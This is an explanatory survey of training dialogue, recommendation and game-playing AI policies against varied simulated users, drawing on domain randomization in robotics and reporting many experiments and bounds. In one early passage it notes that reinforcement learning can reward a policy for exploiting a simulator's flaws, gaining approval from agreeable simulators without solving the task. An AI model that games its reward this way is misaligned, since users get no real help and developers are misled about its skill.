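# Training interactive AI systems against populations of diverse simulated users

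## The idea and its origin in robot training

An interactive AI system has to respond to a person several times before its job is done. Examples are a customer-service agent that changes a flight booking, a tutor, or a partner in a cooperative video game. Such systems need a lot of practice, but practising on real people is slow and expensive, and unpleasant for them while the system is still bad. Developers therefore let the system practise on simulated users, also called user simulators, which are programs that play the human side of the interaction. A simulated user is now usually a large language model with an instruction such as "you are a customer who wants a refund".

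Training an interactive AI system against a population means having it practise on many simulated users who differ in what they want, how much they know, how they write and how soon they lose patience. A single simulated user gives it practice with only one sort of person. Developers hope that a system that has learned to handle all of these users will also handle real people it has never encountered. Experiments are needed to test whether it does and to find out which users are worth simulating. Roboticists ran the first experiments of this kind on cameras and mechanical arms.

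### Learning from examples and learning from reward

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next message or action based on what it has seen so far. In a language model, billions of numerical weights encode that rule, and training changes those weights.

One way to change a model's weights is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples. Developers collect transcripts of a skilled agent handling requests well, then adjust the weights to make the model more likely to write what the agent wrote. But skilled agents rarely get into the difficult situations that beginners do, so the transcripts contain few examples of how to recover from them.

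In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from reward. It holds a whole conversation, a program or a judge scores the result (say, 1 if the customer got the right refund and 0 otherwise), and the algorithm makes the choices behind high-scoring conversations more likely. Training therefore needs someone who can reply to whatever the policy says. Stored transcripts are not enough, because the policy may say something that appears in none of them.

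*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) formally models the user as the environment's transition function, which turns one state of the conversation into the next. Role-played simulators, which are general language models instructed to act as users, tend to write predictable, well-organised messages, while real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. A policy trained with these simulators is therefore exposed to a narrow range of the conversations it will later face.

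If a simulated customer always gives the order number in the first message, the policy will never learn to ask for it, because no practice conversation fails when it doesn't ask. Reinforcement learning can also reward a policy for exploiting a simulator's flaws. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) gives the example of simulators that agree with the system's errors, which lets a policy gain approval without solving the task. In the user study by Suh and colleagues, 283 people compared assistants in pairs. The assistant trained on a role-played simulator won 51% of its comparisons with the assistant it had started from, about what chance would produce. Training on a simulator built from real users' messages raised that to 58%.

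### Domain randomization

Roboticists had the same problem with simulated physics. A controller trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's errors, so it performs worse on the real robot. This drop in performance is called the sim-to-real gap. A more accurate simulator would narrow the gap, but it is laborious to build, and its friction, wear and gear slack never quite match the real robot's.

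Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, instead used a method called domain randomization to train a neural network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. For each training image, their program gave the table, floor, robot and objects random colours, gradients or checker patterns, moved the lights and the camera, and added up to ten irrelevant objects. Hardly any of the images looked like a real room. They reasoned that with enough variety, the real world would look to the network like "just another variation".

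The average error on 480 real webcam images was about 1.5 cm, and a robot using these estimates picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy dropped markedly when training used fewer than 1,000 different textures. The kind of variety also mattered. When the researchers left the irrelevant objects out of training, the error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm, however many colours the network had seen. This was supervised learning from labelled images, so no policy was involved yet.

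Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, used the idea to train a control policy, randomizing the physics of the simulation. A simulated robot arm had to push a puck to a target. Before each practice episode, the program drew new values for 95 parameters, such as the mass of each arm segment (from a quarter to four times the default), the puck's friction and the noise in the sensors. On the real arm, a policy trained without randomization failed in all 10 trials. The same kind of network trained with randomization succeeded 67% of the time, and a network with memory, also trained with randomization, succeeded 89% of the time.

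The researchers then removed one source of variation at a time from training to see which had mattered. Success on the real robot was still 64% with fixed arm masses, but fell to 29% with a fixed delay between actions and 25% without sensor noise. Each version had only 12 to 28 trials, but differences this large are hard to attribute to chance. Most of the benefit came from varying the properties for which a mismatch between the simulator and the real arm affected pushing.

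Researchers still had to choose the ranges, a step that *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) automated. Training begins in one simulation, set to values measured on the real hand. From time to time the algorithm sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and measures how well the policy performs there. If average performance is above a threshold, the algorithm widens the range by a step; if it is below a second, lower threshold, the algorithm narrows the range. This keeps the policy training near the limit of what it can do.

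They compared methods on a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions, with 50 successes in a row as the maximum:

| Training | Mean successes, simulation | Mean successes, real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The top two rows are almost level in simulation but differ by about a factor of five on the real hand, so simulator scores did not predict which policy would transfer. The hand-chosen ranges had worked well in the team's earlier work, giving 18.8 successes, but nobody had retuned them after the hardware and the simulator changed. On the Rubik's cube itself, the best policy completed half of a standard scramble in six of ten trials and the full scramble in two.

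According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), randomization helps when the real robot falls within or near the simulated variations, but very wide ranges can make a policy overly cautious even on an ordinary robot. Researchers have since applied the method to language models. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trains agents that call software tools, using noisy text in place of sensor noise and failed calls in place of weak motors. Training against diverse simulated users is a small further step, in which people are randomized instead of physics.

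### Three things to maximize

A population needs an objective, because a policy that is better with one user may be worse with another. Write $p(u)$ for the probability of meeting simulated user $u$ in training, and $J(\pi,u)$ for the average score of policy $\pi$ with that user. The usual choice is the average score over the population:

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_u p(u)\, J(\pi,u)$$

Peng and colleagues maximized average performance across simulations that varied in their physical parameters instead of their users. When the simulations vary by user, a policy can have a high average and still fail a rare user completely.

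The cautious alternative is to maximize the score with the worst user:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; J(\pi,u)$$

Here the probabilities no longer matter, only who is in the population. That makes the objective fragile, because if the population includes one customer whom no policy could satisfy, every policy has the same worst score and training has nothing left to improve. Some later work on game partners lets an adversary pick the hard cases, and has to guard against this problem.

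Between the two lies the average over the worst fraction:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{u \sim p}\big[\,J(\pi,u) \;\big|\; J(\pi,u) \le y_\varepsilon(\pi)\,\big]$$

where $y_\varepsilon(\pi)$ is the score that cuts off the worst share $\varepsilon$ of the population. With $\varepsilon = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\varepsilon$ shrinks it approaches the worst-user score. The quantity is known as conditional value at risk.

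Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, turned it into a training method. In each round they drew 240 versions of a simulated hopping robot, with different mass, friction, damping and inertia, and ran the policy once on each. They then updated the policy using only the worst-scoring runs. For the first 100 rounds they kept all the runs, because training on failures alone from the start was unstable. They tested the finished policies across a grid of robot versions:

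| Trained on | Mean score | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One typical robot | 1710 | 414 |
| Average over all robots | 3224 | 1354 |
| Worst 10% of runs | 3063 | 2848 |
| Worst 5% of runs | 2889 | 2633 |

A score above 2500 roughly means that the robot hopped to the end without falling over. Variety alone nearly doubled the mean score. Concentrating on the worst tenth of runs then lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Concentrating on the worst twentieth instead lowered both numbers. These results all come from simulation. The method would be harder to apply to conversation because it selects bad runs, and a bad run can come from a hard user or from bad luck with an easy one. People are much more random than hopping robots, so bad luck would account for more of the selected runs.

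### An example with three users

Take an invented booking agent and three kinds of customer. The cooperative one explains everything, the terse one answers in two or three words, and the mind-changing one asks for Tuesday and then wants Thursday. Two policies have these success rates:

| | Cooperative | Terse | Mind-changing | Equal weights | Real shares (90%, 5%, 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.845 |
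| Policy B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.785 |

A developer who trains on the three kinds of customer in equal numbers and maximizes the average will pick B, which wins by a wide margin. But if nine out of ten real customers are cooperative, B fails 21.5% of all customers, while A would fail 15.5%. If the other two kinds are equally common, A does better on average only when more than 75% of customers are cooperative.

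B is still better for the worst user (0.6 against 0.2) and for the worst tenth of real customers, the terse and the mind-changing ones together (0.65 against 0.35). Choosing between the policies means deciding whether serving that difficult tenth decently justifies six more failures per hundred customers. That depends on whom the service is for, which simulation cannot settle. Simulation helps only if the developer knows which objective and weights were used.

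Giving the policy memory can soften the conflict. A and B each treat all customers the same way. A policy that identified the type of customer could act like A with cooperative customers and like B with the rest, for success rates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Its average would be 0.73 with equal weights and 0.875 with the real shares, better than A or B in both cases. Even if it misidentified the type one time in ten and then used the wrong style throughout, it would still average 0.71 and 0.863.

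Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, write the guessing down as Bayes' rule. The user's type $u$ is hidden, the policy holds a belief $b_t(u)$ about it, and each reply updates the belief:

$$b_{t+1}(u) \;\propto\; P(\text{reply} \mid \text{conversation so far}, u)\; b_t(u)$$

Say a terse customer sends a three-word reply 80% of the time, and customers of the other two kinds each do so 10% of the time. After one such reply, a policy that starts from equal thirds assigns an 80% probability to the customer being terse. A policy that starts from the real shares assigns only 30%, and needs a second short reply to reach 77%. The training weights therefore matter even for a policy with memory, because they set its starting probabilities. Wan and colleagues also warn that ordinary training tends to favour whatever suits the majority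 group. They add a reward for each message that improves the policy's estimate of what the user is like.

A real policy usually has no explicit list of beliefs, but its memory can come to hold something similar. In simulation, the robot hand of Akkaya and colleagues took about 1.6 seconds longer to flip the cube the first time than it eventually took per flip. When the researchers erased the policy's memory mid-run, the hand slowed down again and then recovered. They could also tell from the memory, with over 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, although they had not trained the policy to record cube size.

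Theoretical work supports this. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved that for a finite set of simulations that includes the real world, a policy with memory has a total loss on the order of $\sqrt{H}$ over $H$ steps, as long as it can always recover from a bad state. The loss per step therefore shrinks as the interaction gets longer. This guarantee does not hold for policies without memory.

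Conversations are short. In the collection of real chats that Suh and colleagues used, 91% ended within five exchanges. A robot hand can use its first few seconds to learn how the cube behaves, but a chatbot that takes two of its five turns to learn about the customer has used up much of the conversation. It also can't tell that a customer will change their mind until they do.

### When training success carries over

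The real shares were known in the example, but usually they are not. A short calculation still gives a limit on how bad the results could be.

Let $p(u)$ be the share of user type $u$ in training and $q(u)$ its share among real users, and let $f(u)$ be the policy's failure rate with that type. Call a type covered if it appears in the training population. Suppose that every covered type is at most $C$ times as common in reality as in training, so $q(u) \le C\,p(u)$, and that a share $e$ of real users belongs to no covered type. Split the real failures into those two groups:

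$$F_{\text{real}} \;=\; \sum_{\text{covered}} q(u) f(u) \;+\; \sum_{\text{uncovered}} q(u) f(u)$$

In the covered group, replace $q(u)$ with the larger $C\,p(u)$. In the uncovered group assume the worst, that the policy fails every time. This gives

$$F_{\text{real}} \;\le\; C \cdot F_{\text{train}} + e$$

With a training failure rate of 5%, $C = 3$ and $e = 10\%$, the real failure rate is at most $3 \times 5\% + 10\% = 25\%$. It reaches 25% only if all the policy's failures in training are on covered types that are three times as common in reality, and the policy also fails with every uncovered user.

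The ceiling is useful only when the failure rate in training is already low. Policy B from the example fails 30% of the time in training, and cooperative customers are 2.7 times as common in reality as in training, so the ceiling is 81%, while the true failure rate was 21.5%. For policy A, the ceiling is above 100%, so it gives no information.

In the formula, adding a new type of user can lower $e$ by covering people who had no counterpart before, but it also raises $C$ because the policy gets less practice with every other type. For a type that makes up 30% of real users, $C$ is 3 when training uses ten equally likely types and 30 when it uses a hundred. At $C = 30$, a 5% failure rate in training guarantees nothing. A larger population is safer only if the policy also gets better at dealing with it, or if the weights move closer to the real shares. The theory of domain randomization has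 a similar penalty. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) points out that the known guarantee for sampling all simulations equally gets worse roughly with the cube of their number, partly because equal sampling ignores any data from the real system. The alternative is to fit the sampling weights to that data.

All of this rests on an assumption that is easy to miss: the same $f(u)$ appears on both sides. The calculation takes for granted that the policy fails with simulated terse customers exactly as often as with real terse customers. If the real failure rate for covered types is up to $d$ higher than the simulated one, the limit becomes

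$$F_{\text{real}} \;\le\; C \cdot F_{\text{train}} + (1-e)\,d + e$$

and with $d = 10$ percentage points the 25% turns into 34%. The bound proved by Chen and colleagues for very large sets of simulations has the same build. One term divides by the probability of drawing a simulation close to the real world, and another grows with the distance that remains.

The simulated population must therefore meet two separate requirements, coverage and realism. Coverage is how much of the variety among real users the population contains, and it governs $C$ and $e$. Realism is how closely each simulated user behaves like the kind of person it represents, and it governs $d$. Neither can replace the other. A perfect imitation of one cooperative customer is realistic but provides almost no coverage. A hundred personas (written descriptions that tell a language model whom to play) may appear to provide broad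 coverage, but if the "impatient" ones all write courteous paragraphs, the policy is in effect training with the same polite customer each time. Language models are prone to this because they tend to produce a few typical answers.

In practice, $d$ is not small either. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), a customer-service agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

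### Where people differ from robots

Peng and colleagues could list their 95 parameters and give most of them a sensible range, but nobody can do the same for the ways people differ. A list for people might include patience and typing style, but also a bad experience with the same company last year, a language the person only partly speaks, or a child in the background. A developer can estimate $C$ for the types on the list, but the share $e$ is much harder to estimate because it consists of the people nobody thought of.

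Absurd variety is also riskier in simulated users than in robot training. Tobin and colleagues could paint a table in purple checks because its colour has no bearing on where the object is, so the model was right to learn to ignore colour. But a policy that talks to users has to respond to what they write. If the simulated terse customers give short answers at random, the policy learns to ignore short answers, and then it ignores a real customer who types "no, Thursday". *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns of a milder form of this problem in robotics, where implausible combinations of parameters can teach a policy to disregard the wrong things, but with simulated users it could happen in every conversation.

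*The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) argues that a flawless user simulator would probably be as hard to build as general human-level AI, but that a flawed one can still be useful. Tobin's crude renderer is a good precedent, though its flaws did not matter for the task. Somebody has to check whether the same is true of a simulated user's flaws.

The last difference is that users react to the policy. A puck has the same friction whichever policy pushes it, but research reviewed in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) has found that people change how they write according to the answers they get and what they think the system can do. Customers will start to put the order number in their first message if an agent always asks for it, and will learn to be terse if it misreads long requests. The real shares $q(u)$ therefore depend on the policy, so a developer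 who measures them under the old system and trains a new one against them is using figures that the new system will change. Suh and colleagues' main simulator was built from conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. To allow for users' reactions, they built a second simulator from people who had talked to other assistants at other times, and kept it out of training to use as a test.

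## Dialogue and recommendation systems trained against several simulators

Dialogue researchers were training policies on simulated users well before roboticists took up domain randomization. They usually built one simulator, trained a policy on it and reported its performance on that same simulator. Readers can't tell from such a score whether the policy has learned to serve customers or only to exploit the simulator.

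### The cross-simulator test

In 2005 Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues measured how misleading such scores could be (*Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*). They built three learned simulators (models trained on what real users said or did) of a customer booking a flight, using recordings of 697 conversations between 97 people and four spoken booking systems with hand-written rules. The simulators exchanged coded intentions, such as "destination: London", instead of sentences.

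The simplest simulator, the Bigram model, chooses each reply based only on the system's last move, using the frequencies found in the recordings. The Levin model restricts replies to those that fit the usual structure of a booking. For example, when the system asks for a date, the simulated customer gives it with some probability, perhaps along with other details. The Pietquin model adds a goal, a memory and a level of satisfaction, which makes the customer more consistent between turns.

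The researchers trained one policy on each simulator for 100,000 conversations. A policy had to obtain and confirm the origin, destination, date and time of a trip. It earned 25 points for obtaining each detail and 25 for confirming it, and lost a point for every action, so a perfect score was a little under 200. The policy trained on the Bigram simulator averaged 129.9 with that simulator. The best hand-written system had scored 108.2, but with real people.

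They then ran a cross-simulator test, scoring each policy on the simulators it had not been trained on. The Bigram policy's score fell to 62.9 on the Pietquin simulator. The policies trained on the two better simulators still performed well on the Bigram one, but all three policies scored about the same there, so the crude simulator was bad for testing as well as for training.

The transcripts showed why the score fell. The Bigram policy often confirmed a detail in passing, with a phrase like "flying to London", and then waited. The Bigram simulator could not learn that such a remark needs no answer, so it kept answering. The Pietquin simulator usually stayed silent if London was right, so the policy lost points turn after turn.

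All three policies also shared a fault that cross-simulator testing could not reveal. They opened by asking for all four details at once. On average they requested over 90% of the missing details in each state, while the hand-written systems requested between 24% and 43%. Real callers would probably have been misheard more often or hung up, but none of the simulators included either effect. Schatzmann and colleagues therefore used only the recordings to measure how closely the booking system's moves in each real conversation matched those the learned policy would have preferred. They then checked whether closer matches went with higher scores. Over 643 conversations the correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for Levin and 0.16 for Bigram. The correlations are weak, but the Bigram policy again came last.

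### Realistic students and random ones

Schatzmann and colleagues concluded that building realistic simulators should be a priority. Two years later, *Comparing User Simulation Models For Dialog Strategy Learning*, by Ai, Tetreault and Litman, described a case in which a less realistic simulator trained the better policy. The system was a spoken physics tutor, and its policy chose between clear feedback ("This is great!") and vague feedback, with the goal of making students sound more certain.

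They built three simulated students from 130 conversations with 26 real ones. The realistic student gave answers that were right or wrong, and certain or uncertain, in the proportions seen in the data for that question and feedback. The restricted random student gave each of these four kinds of answer with equal probability. The fully random student picked any recorded answer, regardless of the question.

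The researchers trained each policy for 40,000 conversations with its simulated student, then tested it on the realistic student. They counted how many of 500 test conversations exceeded the old median certainty, so 250 meant no improvement. In one of four configurations, the policy trained on the restricted random student scored 390, the one trained on the realistic student scored 222, and the one trained on the fully random student scored 192. The policies ranked in the same order in the other three configurations.

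The policy trained with the realistic student lost even when tested on that student, because the recordings were sparse. About a quarter of the possible dialogue states never occurred in them, so a simulator that followed the data rarely led the policy there. The fully random student got 90% of the questions wrong, so its policy spent its training deep in error corrections that seldom came up in testing. The three policies mostly tied on the other measure, average certainty, and no real students took part in the test. Still, the result suggests that with little data it can help to give up some realism for coverage, provided the simulated answers still fit the question.

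### Six simulators and six hundred testers

In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) ran a much fuller comparison that ended with human evaluation. The dialogue system had to find a restaurant, answer questions about it and book a table. Each simulated customer had a goal, such as booking a table for five at 12:15 on Monday at a moderately priced Italian restaurant in the east of the city.

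The simulators differed in how they chose the customer's next move and how they worded it. Three followed an agenda, a set of hand-written rules and probabilities for working through the goal. The other three used a neural network trained on 1,310 human dialogues. In each group, one simulator filled in hand-written templates and another retrieved sentences that real users had written. The third agenda simulator generated sentences with a neural network, and the third simulator in the other group produced the move and its wording together ("end to end").

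Two thirds of the original goals were requests for information and one third were requests for a reservation. Early policies came to favour the more common task, so the researchers added reservation goals until there were equal numbers of each. They chose this balance to help the policy learn, rather than to reflect how often real diners make each request.

A policy earned 1 for success, lost 1 for failure and lost 0.1 for each extra turn. The researchers trained one policy per simulator, then had every policy hold 200 conversations with every simulator. They also recruited 100 people per policy on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, gave them the same kind of goals and asked whether the system had solved their problem. The table gives success rates in per cent, with a partial solution counting as half in the last row:

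| Tested with | Agenda, templates | Agenda, retrieved | Agenda, generated | Learned, templates | Learned, retrieved | Learned, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 97.5 | 96.0 | 79.0 | 30.5 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| Agenda, retrieved | 54.0 | 90.0 | 78.5 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.5 |
| Agenda, generated | 72.5 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 35.5 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| Learned, templates | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 73.0 |
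| Learned, retrieved | 92.5 | 97.5 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 93.5 | 63.0 |
| Learned, end to end | 77.0 | 82.0 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 70.5 | 77.0 |
| Average | 82.0 | 93.5 | 88.2 | 61.6 | 57.3 | 46.1 |
| People | 81.4 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 78.1 | 82.3 | 60.7 |

Each column is one policy, named after the simulator that trained it. The policy trained with the learned simulator with templates succeeded 99% of the time with that simulator, but at most 35.5% of the time with any agenda simulator. The three policies trained with agenda simulators lost little in the opposite test, each succeeding 98.5% of the time with that same learned simulator. The 2005 results showed a similar asymmetry, but here the hand-written simulators trained more robust policies than the simulators built from human data did.

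Shi and colleagues traced this to missing behaviour in the learned simulators, which had picked up the common patterns in the human dialogues and neglected the less common ones. For instance, the agenda simulators had an explicit rule for asking whether there was anything else, while the learned simulators asked this less often. Policies trained on the learned simulators therefore had little practice in answering when a real customer asked.

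Averages across simulators were a better guide to how people ranked the policies than home scores were. The top two policies and the worst one were the same by simulator average as in the human results, while home scores were nearly useless for comparing the five better policies. But the averages were poor predictors of the actual success rates with people. The learned-template policy, for example, failed most of its conversations with agenda customers but solved 78.1% of real people's problems.

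Ten volunteers had also read simulated conversations and rated the simulators out of 5. They rated the learned simulator with templates highest, at 4.74, and gave the agenda simulator with retrieved sentences, which trained the best policy, only 3.74. Readers and testers both put the end-to-end simulator last. Among the other four, the simulators that readers rated higher tended to produce policies that did worse with people. Five simulators are too few to establish a general rule, and the human success rates have margins of 5 to 7 points. Still, a simulated conversation can evidently read well because it lacks the awkward moments that a policy needs to practise handling.

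The researchers credit the best policy's success to varied language, since its simulator used retrieval and had a vocabulary of 383 words, compared with 180 for the one that used templates. These two agenda simulators share the same rules, and their policies scored 90.6% and 81.4% with people, which fits that explanation. But the agenda simulator with generated sentences had the smallest vocabulary of all, 159 words, and trained a policy that did just as well, which the explanation doesn't account for. Its clumsy sentences may have acted as a kind of noise, but the experiment can't show whether they did.

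### Several simulators in one training run

Each of these policies was still trained on only one simulator. In *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a single policy on several of Shi and colleagues' simulators. Simple ways of doing this have drawbacks. Building one new simulator from the merged conversations of all the others fixes the mixture in advance. If the policy trains on each simulator in turn until it stops improving, it may forget how to handle the earlier ones. Picking a simulator at random for each conversation avoids forgetting but wastes practice on customers the policy already serves well.

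Their method starts with random picks and then adapts. At intervals, the policy holds test conversations with every simulator $j$, which gives a success rate $\bar{x}_j$. The probability of meeting that simulator next is then

$$p_j \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\bar{x}_j + b_j - \tau \min_k \bar{x}_k}, \qquad b_j = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{T_j}}$$

where $t$ counts the training conversations so far, $T_j$ counts those with simulator $j$, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the method favours difficult simulators. Take success rates of 90%, 80% and 50%, with $\tau = 0.75$ and $b_j = 0.07$ for all three. The policy then spends 19%, 23% and 58% of its practice with them. This is a gentler version of what Rajeswaran and colleagues did when they trained on the worst tenth of robot runs: the hard cases get more weight, but the easy ones never disappear.

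The term $b_j$ comes from a standard algorithm for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts, where it is a bonus that favors machines the player has rarely tried. Here it is in the denominator, so it makes a rarely used simulator slightly less likely to be chosen. Every simulator still has some probability of being chosen, and this is what protects the policy against forgetting.

Liu and colleagues found that policies trained on several simulators did better than those trained on any single one, both in automatic tests and with human evaluators. The advantage also held on simulators not used in training. This is direct evidence, at least for a restaurant task, that training with varied simulated users helps a policy work with real ones.

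### When more variety makes training worse

Building six simulators by hand is slow. A program can produce the variety instead, but Tang, Kulkarni and Yang (2021) found in *High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* that this could easily do harm. They started from one rule-based simulator and used a larger version of the restaurant data that also covered hotels, trains, taxis and other services.

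Their method repeats a cycle:

1. The policy talks to the rule-based simulator from start to finish, and the program stores every turn.
2. Five small neural networks learn to imitate that simulator. Each takes the customer's goal and the system's moves so far and gives a probability for every possible customer move. The networks have the same design but start from different random weights, so they end up behaving somewhat differently.
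3. The program goes back to a turn in a stored conversation and lets one of the imitations play the customer from there, for at most five turns.
4. The policy trains on the original conversations and the new branches together, with about one branch turn for every five original turns.

The method controls quality by keeping the imitations' branches short, not by filtering out bad conversations afterward. If an imitation makes a mistake in 5% of its turns, a branch of five turns is free of mistakes 77% of the time, but a conversation of fifteen turns only 46%. In practice the figure for long conversations would be even lower, because one odd move leads to situations the imitation has never seen.

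Tang and colleagues compared this with training on no imitations and with "full diversification", in which the imitations play the customer for whole conversations. They did so with three reinforcement learning algorithms, and these were the success rates in per cent:

| Algorithm | No imitations | Full diversification | Short, occasional branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 77.9 | 69.0 | 84.5 |
| DQN | 74.4 | 72.1 | 85.2 |
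| GDPL | 86.5 | 72.8 | 93.2 |

Unrestricted variety gave worse results than no variety with all three algorithms, and the gap was almost 14 points with the strongest. The researchers then varied one setting at a time, using GDPL. Success rose as the number of imitations increased from one to five, then fell at seven and nine, even though the imitations continued to grow more different from one another. Intermediate values also worked best for the length of the branches (five turns) and their share of training (0.2).

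All the networks copied the same rule-based customer, so where two of them disagreed, at least one had copied it wrongly. Their variety came from these errors rather than from customers with different goals or habits. The researchers also tested every policy only on the original rule-based simulator, sixteen years after Schatzmann and colleagues had warned against testing on the training simulator. Full diversification moved training away from the test customer, so some loss was to be expected. The experiment shows that simulator errors are a poor substitute for differences between people, though a few of them can still be useful in training. It leaves open whether the branches would have helped with real customers.

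### A policy that infers which users it faces

Recommendation systems have more data than restaurant bots, but any one user's history is still short, so many different simulators fit it about equally well. *Sim2Rec* (2023) uses that uncertainty as the source of variety in its simulators. Its users were drivers for DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, and it aimed to keep them engaged over the long term, which a policy that pursues only the next response may fail to do.

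*Sim2Rec* learns a set of simulators from drivers' past behaviour, each a different guess about how drivers react to recommendations. To help the policy distinguish between them, it adds an inference module, a network that takes a driver's responses so far and a summary of how others in the same group are behaving, and compresses them into a short list of numbers describing the pattern of reactions. The policy receives those numbers with the driver's current situation, so it can learn to recommend differently to drivers who react strongly and those who hardly react. No one has to label real drivers, because the module keeps inferring these patterns from their responses after deployment.

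### Shopping simulators in 2026

Recommendation agents now hold conversations with simulated shoppers. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of such agents, warns that they can still overfit to a simulator's quirks and that small errors in simulated reactions add up when a policy is judged on its long-term effects.

*SimRec* (2026) trains an agent to search a shop, ask questions and recommend products, and tests three language models as the simulated shopper. When Kimi-K2.6 replaced Qwen3.6-Plus, the agent's top hundred included slightly more of the suitable products (up 0.78 percentage points), but its first suggestion was right less often (down 1.66 points). With GLM-5.1, all the measures improved. These changes are small compared with the collapses of 2005 and 2019. The comparison can't show which model behaves most like a real shopper, since the agent may score higher because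 the simulated shopper is more helpful.

*UserArena* (2026) compares simulated shoppers with real ones. An online shop had tested two ways of ranking products on its live site and measured the change in how often people clicked. The researchers ran the same two rankings on 10,000 simulated shoppers, half on each, and divided the simulated change by the real one, so a score of 1 means the two changes matched. The closest simulator, OPTD, scored 0.713. STA scored 0.297, and Qwen3.5-2B, a small general language model, scored 0.004.

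A policy trained on that last simulator would get almost no reward for switching to the ranking that real customers clicked on more. The larger models GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna instead overestimated the customers' response. The test used only one pair of rankings, so a simulator that did well on it might do badly on another pair.

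## Game partners generated without human data

Dialogue researchers built their simulated users from recordings of people or from hand-written rules. In games, reinforcement learning can produce practice partners without either, because the game's rules fix what a player can do and the score measures how well two players work together. A policy trained only with such partners has had no exposure to human behaviour, so if it works well with people, the reason must be its own skill, the variety of its partners, or people's ability to adapt to it.

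### Overcooked and private conventions

Most of this research uses Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version to test how well an AI works with people it has never met, a problem now called zero-shot coordination. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them.

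The five standard kitchens require different kinds of coordination. In Cramped Room the cooks mainly have to keep out of each other's way. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop where the cooks can avoid blocking each other by walking in the same direction. Counter Circuit is a longer loop where passing onions across the middle counter is faster than carrying them round. In Asymmetric Advantages each cook can make soup alone but is closer to either the onions or the serving hatch. In Forced Coordination a counter separates the cooks, and one has the onions and dishes while the other has the pots.

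The simplest way to train a cook is self-play, in which a policy practises with copies of itself. Self-play has produced policies that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games without training with a person. Carroll and colleagues argued that this works because the players are opponents. A policy prepared for the best possible opponent does even better when a human opponent makes a mistake, but in a cooperative game the mistake hurts both players. In one of their small examples, a policy picks a move worth 8 points if its partner makes the matching move. If the partner makes the other move, the pair gets 1 point, the worst result in the game.

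A policy and its copy also settle on habits that other players don't know. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play policies used only the top pot, and stood waiting for soup from it while the human was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they played as if all traffic went one way, and kept colliding with people who came the other way until the people gave up. Such habits are conventions, meaning that several would work equally well as long as both players followed the same one. Self-play doesn't train a policy to follow the others, because its partner changes habits whenever it does.

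Carroll and colleagues also recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They trained a network to copy the players' moves in half of these games, and used this learned simulator to train a policy. They had 60 people play, each with one kind of policy. The policy trained with the learned simulator scored higher than the one trained through self-play in three of the five kitchens and did about as well in the other two.

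This looks like evidence for realism, though the researchers noted that the policy may instead have gained from meeting more situations, because the learned simulator was more erratic than a self-play partner. They thought this unlikely, partly because population-based training had done no better than self-play. In population-based training, several cooks learn by playing with one another, and copies of the best periodically replace the worst. But this was a weak test of whether variety helps, because the population had only three cooks and the copying makes them more alike.

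### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) based their method in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* on the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had doubted. The method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages. First, they trained 32 cooks separately by self-play, each from different random starting weights. Because the cooks never trained together, they could arrive at different conventions, such as moving round the ring in opposite directions. The researchers saved each cook before any training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end. These saved versions, called checkpoints, stand in for beginners, average players and experts, and need no extra training because every cook passes through these skill levels anyway.

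In the second stage, the researchers froze all 96 partners so that they no longer learned, and trained a new policy as a best response to them, meaning the policy with the highest average score over the population. The new policy played each game with a randomly chosen partner. Its network had a memory, and it had to do all the adapting.

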